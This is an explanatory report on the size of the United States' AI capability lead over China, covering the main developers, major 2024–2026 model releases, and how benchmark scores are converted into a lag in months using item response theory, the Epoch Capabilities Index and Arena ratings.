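# The AI capability lead of the United States over China: how it is measured, whether it lasts, and how Chinese developers catch up

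## The competing developers and what a lead means

The United States' lead over China in artificial intelligence (AI) is the gap in capability between the best AI models American companies have built and the best Chinese companies have built. These are large language models, programs that read and write text, write software, interpret images and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks on their own. Throughout the current boom, American companies have held the frontier, meaning the highest capability of any publicly released model at a given date, and Chinese companies have followed some months behind. Governments care about the gap because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to preserve it. Investors care because American companies can't charge as much when a cheaper Chinese model is nearly as good. People disagree about how large the lead is and how Chinese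 developers keep reducing it.

### The developers

Three American companies compete for first place: Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT), and Google (Gemini). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls the frontier largely a contest among these three. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, rank behind them. The three also lead the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, compiles from nine benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and a Google model came sixth.

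The Chinese field is wider, and its companies have more unusual origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi, and the e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the smaller company MiniMax also build models and are strong in video. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reports that on a single day in July 2026, MiniMax launched a system that generates video with sound and ByteDance launched a new version of its video model Seedance. Gul names nine more developers, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, and argues that this breadth is a strength because China would stay in the race even if one or two companies failed.

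The frontier AI lead that writers often call "Western" is American. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada sell models that let customers keep control of their sensitive data, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. Neither company had a model among the leaders in October. Sakana AI, in Japan, claims top-level performance for its Fugu Ultra, but the system relies on calls to the American laboratories' models. The AI laboratory DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google, an American company.

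### How a model is made

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). After every wrong prediction, the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. Thousands of specialised chips do this for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

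Post-training makes a model useful. The developer shows the model worked examples of good answers, then sets it problems in mathematics or programming whose solutions a computer can check, and adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to a correct result. This stage teaches the model to reason, use tools and follow instructions, and a company can repeat it on a model it already has. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, then post-trained it further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

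Running the model for users then costs more money, because chips must process every token it reads or writes. "Compute" means the processing power used in all of these stages. A company short of chips therefore has to choose between training its next model and serving customers of its current one.

Developers give outsiders access to a model in two main ways. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and charge per token for an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends text and receives the model's answer. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter this open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. Most leading American models are closed and most leading Chinese ones have been open, though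 this is changing. Alibaba kept its new flagship closed, unlike earlier ones, and priced it at $1.50 per million input tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). It is unauthorised when the student's developer breaks the teacher's terms of service or bypasses its access restrictions to collect those outputs.

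### Four meanings of a lead

Newspaper reports use the word "lead" for at least four quantities, and these can move in opposite directions.

The easiest measure to look up is the score gap, the difference in points between two models on the same date. It depends heavily on the choice of test. In late October 2026, Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Within days, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index with harder tasks, in which tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the total score. Kimi K3.1 Pro now scored 46 points and GPT-6 Astra 57, and the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Developers cannot train on private questions, so the old scores may have overstated the ability of Moonshot's model. But hard tests also spread strong models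 further apart than easy ones do, and the total scores alone are not enough to tell how much each cause contributed.

A lag is the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other side reaching it. A small gap in scores can go with a long lag. In November 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's newly released Kimi K2 Thinking. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, the model scored 89.3%, while Anthropic's Opus 4, on sale since May of that year, scored 90.2%. The gap was less than a point, yet on this test Moonshot had not reached a level that Anthropic had reached more than five months earlier. Strong models were already close to the top of the exam's range, so scores were rising slowly. DeepSeek's May 2025 model had scored 89.0%, so the best Chinese score in CAISI's comparison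 had risen by only 0.3 points by November. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises with far more room for improvement, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. One exam is not enough to establish the lag. A difference of less than a point may be partly luck, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Kimi K2 Thinking scored five points above Opus 4.

Some people mean a lead in unreleased models, which companies are still training or testing and which comparisons of released models leave out. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Seven weeks later both were out, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) included their scores. But an unreleased model is not necessarily better than the released ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on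 the Intelligence Index of the time, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Chinese companies are also working on unreleased models. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reported that the names of three unreleased DeepSeek models appeared in the company's public code in October.

A country can also lead in chips, or in how widely its models are used, without having the best model. The United States bars the sale of the best Nvidia processors to China, and although smugglers have brought many in, as Axios reports, Chinese developers still have fewer than they want. Some train on domestic hardware instead. Gul says that Meituan built its LongCat 2.0 without any Nvidia chips. China does well in adoption. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese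 state news agency Xinhua, reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That figure leaves out closed American models, which nobody can download. Users also don't always pick the most capable open model. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at the time, but after a month it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek-R1 had after its first month.

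### Releases that changed opinion

DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2026), made the Chinese industry famous abroad. R1 was an open-weight reasoning model. Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and OpenAI had released the first well-known one only the previous autumn. American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value, according to Gul. Investors reacted to cost as much as to quality, since a little-known company had come close to the frontier on what looked like a small budget.

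Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, showed that DeepSeek was not the only capable Chinese developer. CAISI found that the model was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 and trailed the leading American models, but noted that a growing number of Chinese companies could build models at this level.

The next big release instead reassured many in Washington. DeepSeek released a preview of V4, including the large V4 Pro, on 24 April 2026, and CAISI placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. In June Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2, which did well at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with software tools. CAISI had found Kimi K2 Thinking weak at such tasks seven months earlier.

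On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on its Kimi blog, and it published the weights eleven days later. Axios declared America's commanding lead gone. There was real evidence for this, but it was narrow. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, such as building web pages, on Arena, a site where people compare the answers of rival models. On the broader Artificial Analysis index, it ranked third, behind those two models. That was still higher than expected from the April estimate, and Fable 5 had been out only since June.

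Both sides have since released newer models. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60. A day later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced another Google model in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, promising frontier-level performance in complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. The ranking of American models also depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which tested models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

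Among Chinese developers, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). DeepSeek's latest release was an October update of V4.1-Flash, a cheaper open-weight model. Xinhua's *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a review of the month's AI news, lists Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which can now interpret images, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max as other November releases. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max outscored Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks. Alibaba chose both the tests and the model to compare against, and Artificial Analysis was ranking Fable 5.1's successor by the next day.

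### Two explanations for catching up

Chinese developers keep reaching levels that American developers reached earlier, but people disagree about how they do it. One explanation is that they do it through their own work: good engineers, published research, and methods that get more out of scarce chips. Moonshot says its own architecture and training methods raised its computing efficiency by 250% for Kimi K3. If this is the main explanation, Chinese developers would keep catching up even if American companies shut them out completely.

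The other explanation is that Chinese developers borrow from the leader, mainly through distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a huge scale. If borrowing explains most of their progress, the lag should grow when they lose access, and they should find it much easier to approach the frontier than to pass it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, does not believe that Kimi K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation", even though his employer would gain from blaming copyists. Both explanations can hold for the same model, since a developer may pre-train by its own methods and borrow in post-training, so the dispute is over how much each contributes.

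## How test scores are turned into a lead in months

Nobody can judge between those explanations without knowing how long the lag is, but no test gives its result in months. Testers first reduce a model's results on many benchmarks to a single score, then convert the difference between two models' scores into time. Their choices at both stages can change the estimated lag by several months.

### From thousands of answers to one score

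The calculation starts with a table that has a row for every model, a column for every task, and a mark in each cell for success or failure. The marks depend on the test conditions as well as on the model. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it controlled how many tokens each model could use and what supporting software it had. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics problems, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Published studies often leave such settings out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models and found that only 21.2% of the full articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

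The simplest overall score would be the average of each row. But an average depends on how hard the tasks happen to be, and different models have often taken different tests. CAISI instead uses item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its version has one formula:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. The logistic function σ (sigma) converts any number into a probability. Its formula is σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and the chance approaches 100% as θ rises further above δ. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because it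 describes each task by a single number, its difficulty.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer program searches for the combination of values that best reproduces the table. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they took different tests, provided that results from enough other models link those tests. The method can also estimate missing results. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 hacking challenges in its CTF-Archive-Diamond benchmark and estimated from those that V4 would solve 32% of the whole set.

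CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and, within a domain, to each benchmark. Otherwise a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would far outweigh one with thirty. But this also means a benchmark counts for more when it is the only one in its domain. CAISI tested V4 on three mathematics benchmarks and one abstract reasoning benchmark, the puzzle set ARC-AGI-2. Going by these tests alone, ARC-AGI-2 counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. V4 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 and by no more than three on any of the mathematics benchmarks, so weighting every benchmark equally, regardless of domain, would probably have produced a smaller gap.

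The formula also simplifies by treating ability as a single number and every task as equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises another problem: statisticians developed the standard tools for human exams, but AI benchmarks have fewer test takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI's fit for V4 covered 35 models, so it had at most 35 results for estimating the difficulty of any one task.

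### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI reports a model's ability in points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1.

This works because the formula can be rewritten as odds = e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their abilities. A given gap in points therefore means the same ratio of odds on an easy task as on a hard one.

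In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points. Since 460 / 400 = 1.15, and 10 to the power of 1.15 is about 14, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. V4's odds are then 9 / 14 = 0.64 to 1, which is a probability of about 39%. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 solves it 88% of the time. On a harder task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 solves it only 7% of the time. A gap that is barely noticeable in everyday use can therefore be decisive in difficult work.

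The ratio of 14 applies to single tasks, not to the average over a benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 scored 46%, or odds of about 3.8 and 0.85, a ratio of only 4.4. Benchmarks include easy tasks that both models solve and hard tasks that neither solves, which bring their average scores closer together.

CAISI gives both scores a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, plus or minus 40, and the ratio of odds is between about 11 and 18. The interval widens with fewer tasks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a less certain score than other models because the score is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. These intervals don't account for the choice of tests, which may matter more.

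### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes another widely used score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It applies a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The ECI starts from a model's overall score on each benchmark, not from its answers to single tasks, so Epoch can include results that developers and other testers have published. The formula has one more number than CAISI's:

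expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α (alpha) describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near its level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI is better at ranking models of similar strength, but models go from failing to mastering it sooner.

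The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so its results would stay the same if 100 were added to every C and D, or if the scale were stretched and the slopes shrank to match. A score therefore has meaning only in relation to other scores. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

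Epoch AI gives each model a central estimate and a 90% interval, except for the two anchor models, which have no interval because the other models' intervals are measured relative to them. In Epoch's data from September 2026, V4 Pro scores 149.2, with an interval of 147.5 to 151.2. The American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, so that interval alone spans more than three months of progress.

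Scores also change after publication, because Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in an Epoch analysis that ran to the end of May 2026 and 161.7 in the September data. The model had not changed, but the difference equals two months' progress.

The bigger simplification is again the use of a single number for capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't really one quantity, and their results show where the assumption fails. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field. The ECI also differs from CAISI's score in its weights, which nobody sets by hand and which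 are larger for the benchmarks that carry the most information about capability.

### From points to months

A tester can measure the lead by finding how long ago the leader first reached the follower's present score, or by dividing today's score gap by the number of points the frontier gains in a year. The two methods would give the same answer if the frontier rose in a straight line, but they can differ because it stays flat for weeks and then jumps when a company releases a better model.

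The two methods give different lags for V4, which DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026. Matching gives 8.5 months, because the first American model at or above V4's ECI was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. CAISI's estimate is similar, at about eight months, since V4 also performed about as well as GPT-5 in CAISI's tests. Division gives 10.7 months, because the best American model on the day of V4's release, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 12.5 points ahead, and the rate used is 14 points a year. A new release by the leader can add months to the result of division without changing the result of matching. GPT-5.5 Pro was one day old, and if OpenAI had released its GPT-5.5 models a week later, the best American model would have been GPT-5.4 Pro and division would have given 8.0 months.

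Matching also has several versions. The table applies four rules to V4, all using the September data.

| Rule | Point of comparison | V4's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Last American frontier model below V4's score | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | 10.4 months |
| First American model at or above V4's score | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Last day on which the best American model was within one point of V4 | 6 October 2025, the day before GPT-5 Pro's release | 6.6 months |
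| Score gap divided by 14 points a year | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 10.7 months |

Epoch AI used the one-point rule in its comparison of American and Chinese models. The rule measures the lag from when the leader clearly passes the follower's level, not from when it first reaches that level, which makes the lag shorter. A small difference in score can also change the result substantially. GPT-5 Pro scored 1.05 points above V4. If it had scored a tenth of a point lower, it would have counted as equal to V4, and V4's lag would have dropped to 5.2 months.

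Epoch AI reported that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At 14 points a year, however, 8 points is about seven months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defined catching up. It resampled its benchmark scores at random many times and recalculated the index each time. If an open model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treated it as having caught up. An open model therefore counted as equal unless it was clearly worse. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. The remaining month probably comes from the uneven spacing of releases. Four months is a sensible estimate of how far behind open models are beyond reasonable statistical doubt, but six or seven months is a better guess at the actual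 lag.

Fitting trend lines reduces the influence of single releases. CAISI takes every model that was the best from its country when it came out, starting with OpenAI's o1, and fits one straight line for each country. The horizontal distance between the lines is an average lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) applied both matching and trend lines to Kimi K3. Its score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which meant a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while the trend lines gave 6.1 months. Epoch has since scored Kimi K3 almost two points higher than scaling01 had estimated, but still between the same two models, so the matched range holds. Trend lines also smooth over real changes in pace. If Kimi K3 marks a lasting acceleration in China, a line fitted mostly to earlier models will overstate the lag.

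All these methods measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level is the same only if both sides keep moving at the same speed. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April 2026 release. Such a projection depends on guesses about future chips, talent and methods, so nearly all published lags are backward-looking.

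Testers can also compare models on one kind of task at a time instead of using an overall score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months before it on short hacking exercises, and like one released almost seven months before it on long simulated attacks against a computer network. An average would have hidden this difference. The institute considers the result for long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

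### Arena ratings

On Arena, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Elo and Bradley-Terry, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* lists as paired-comparison systems, convert results of this kind into ratings. The mathematics is nearly the same as in CAISI's formula, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B) / 400))

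A and B are the two models' ratings. Only the difference between them matters, and the zero point is arbitrary.

That undermines a figure that circulated widely in 2026. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, put the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model at 2.7%. Their Arena ratings were 1503 and 1464, a difference of 39 points, which is 2.7% of 1464. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the same votes would put the models at 503 and 464, and the gap would be 8.4%. The difference in points is still meaningful, because under the formula it corresponds to users preferring the American model in about 56% of comparisons, leaving ties aside.

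A win rate of 56% may mean that the two models are nearly equal on the requests people typically bring to Arena. But votes reflect only the differences users notice. When both models handle an easy request well, users choose based on tone or layout, and few can check a long proof or a large program before voting. To convert the 39-point gap into a lag in months, one would have to find the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's rating.

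### Other yardsticks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with 50% probability. Hours of work are easier for a non-specialist to understand than ECI points. The two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, and when Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, the 8-point gap between open and closed models means that the best closed model's time horizon is about three times as long. If the best closed model can handle a six-hour task, the best open one can handle a two-hour task. scaling01 estimates that time horizons in software double about every four months, which would make the gap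 between six and seven months, close to the result of division. But the evidence on time horizons is strongest for software, and a 50% success rate is too low for work in which mistakes are expensive.

Artificial Analysis index scores appear soon after a model's release and are easy to read, but the company chooses how much each test counts. scaling01 calculated that agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the version in use in July 2026, and argued that the index measures everyday usefulness better than general capability. The choice of index affected the estimated lag more than the choice of method did. Matching Kimi K3 to American models with similar scores gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on this index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The ECI is the better guide to general capability because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is. But it also relies heavily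 on public benchmarks, and Epoch warns that developers of open-weight models may train harder for these, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

For a buyer, the price of a given level of capability may matter more than which model is the most capable. CAISI looked for an American model about as capable as V4 and not much more expensive per token, and chose GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 against V4's 800. On tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. UK AISI compared V4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which performed equally well on short hacking exercises, and found that V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. V4 is therefore about as cheap as GPT-5.4 mini in the first comparison and some 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 in the second. Both comparisons use list prices, which may not reflect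 the cost of running the models. They also leave out every task that only one of the two models can solve, including the work for which a customer would pay extra for the leading model.

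## How large the lead has been since 2023, and why estimates differ

Since 2023, the best Chinese model has on average been about as capable as the best American model from seven months earlier. Epoch AI calculated this in early 2026 by applying its one-point rule to every day of the period. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. Estimates published later in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to eight months. The lag does change over time, but much of this disagreement comes from what people chose to test.

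### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3

The 14-month lag dates from spring 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by Epoch's count no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. But American companies had made little progress in the meantime, so DeepSeek-V2, released that month, scored only 3 points below the best American model at the time.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and the American frontier began to rise much faster. The table tracks the Chinese frontier from May 2024 to July 2026, using Epoch AI's data from September 2026. The lag is the time between the release of the first American model that scored at least as high as the Chinese model and the release of the Chinese model itself.

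| Chinese model | Release | Best American model that day | Score gap (ECI points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.0 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | o1-mini | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | 28 May 2025 | o3 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | o3-pro | 2.7 | 3.3 |
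| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the shortest time lag behind the US models of any Chinese model. On 25 December 2024, the best Chinese model was 13.6 points behind OpenAI's o1, released eight days earlier. DeepSeek released V3 the next day and R1 less than four weeks later, which cut the gap to 3 points. Alibaba narrowed it to 2.7 points in July 2025, but GPT-5 came out 13 days later and pushed it back above 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro widened it further in November 2025, to almost 9 points in Epoch's data at the time and 7 in its September data. The two figures differ because Epoch has since revised both sides' scores.

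These figures measure the lag on the day a Chinese model is released, when it is smallest. Between releases, the lag grows by a day every day. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025, and although several Chinese models came within a point or two of it that year, none passed it until Kimi K2.5. By then the lag had reached 9.4 months, and Kimi K2.5 cut it to 5.7. Careful estimates made just before and just after its release could therefore have differed by almost four months.

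Epoch AI has also tracked open-weight models, and most of the best ones are now Chinese. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag of open models since January 2023 at three months and 7 points. For January to May 2026 it put the lag at four months and 8 points, counting an open model as level with a closed one unless it was significantly worse. The lag for open models is shorter than the lag for Chinese models partly because the open group includes Meta's Llama models, which outscored every Chinese model for much of 2023 and part of 2024.

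Kimi K3 narrowed the gap from 8.9 points to 5.2 in July 2026, scoring 157.3 against Claude Fable 5's 162.5. At the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, that gap equals 4.4 months, the same result as the matching method. Axios reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Commentators immediately disagreed about the new gap. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. The AI newsletter Interconnects estimated three to five months, down from six to nine.

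In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged that the model continued the existing trend, because its preliminary ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend line. Epoch's later score is almost two points higher, which would put Kimi K3 six or seven weeks ahead of that line. The uncertainty in the score is larger than that difference, so thezvi may still be right.

### Estimates of near parity

The estimates that put China closest are mostly percentages. Stanford's AI Index found in April 2026 that the gap had largely closed, based on the 2.7% difference in Arena ratings, according to Caixin Global's summary (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure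 had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

The percentage gap between two models depends partly on how close their scores are to the test's maximum. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 were 2% apart in mathematics, where both had nearly perfect scores, and 42% apart on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), which drew on three data sources covering 447 models, found that the gap in March 2026 was between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the metric.

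Bloomberg Intelligence's figure also moved with one kind of ability, agentic coding. The firm linked the fall in June to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of a global ranking for that skill. On the ECI the gap widened that month, from 8.2 points to 8.9, because Anthropic released Fable 5 and because GLM-5.2 scored below Alibaba's best model. Both results can be correct, since China had become highly competitive at one commercially important task while the broader gap grew slightly.

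### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4

The US government's estimate of the lag is much longer. On 1 May 2026 CAISI published its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. It performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

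| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
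| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, and on average four points behind. It beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics contests. The long lag comes from the other three benchmarks, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, which has let few outsiders see the tasks CAISI used. CAISI assembled the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond from a platform developed at Arizona State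 University, and does not count them as held-out.

A sceptical commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* offered two readings of the study. DeepSeek might have tuned V4 for public benchmarks, leaving it weaker on unfamiliar ones. Less charitably, the government had found that "US models do best on benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter added that agents are difficult to test, and that testers can skew the result by overlooking set-up faults more often for one country's models. A Chinese government test might reach the opposite conclusion.

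CAISI has an interest in the outcome. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first study of DeepSeek, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

CAISI answers that it committed itself to the suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. That would have stopped it from dropping tests on which V4 did well, such as the mathematics contests in the table. An advance commitment does not show that the suite was a fair choice, and outsiders cannot check PortBench. But other evidence supports CAISI. Epoch's data, which come largely from public benchmarks, give V4 a lag of 8.5 months. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model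 properly. And it reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests, after finding in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were more expensive. One would not expect that report from a tester looking only for results that favor American models.

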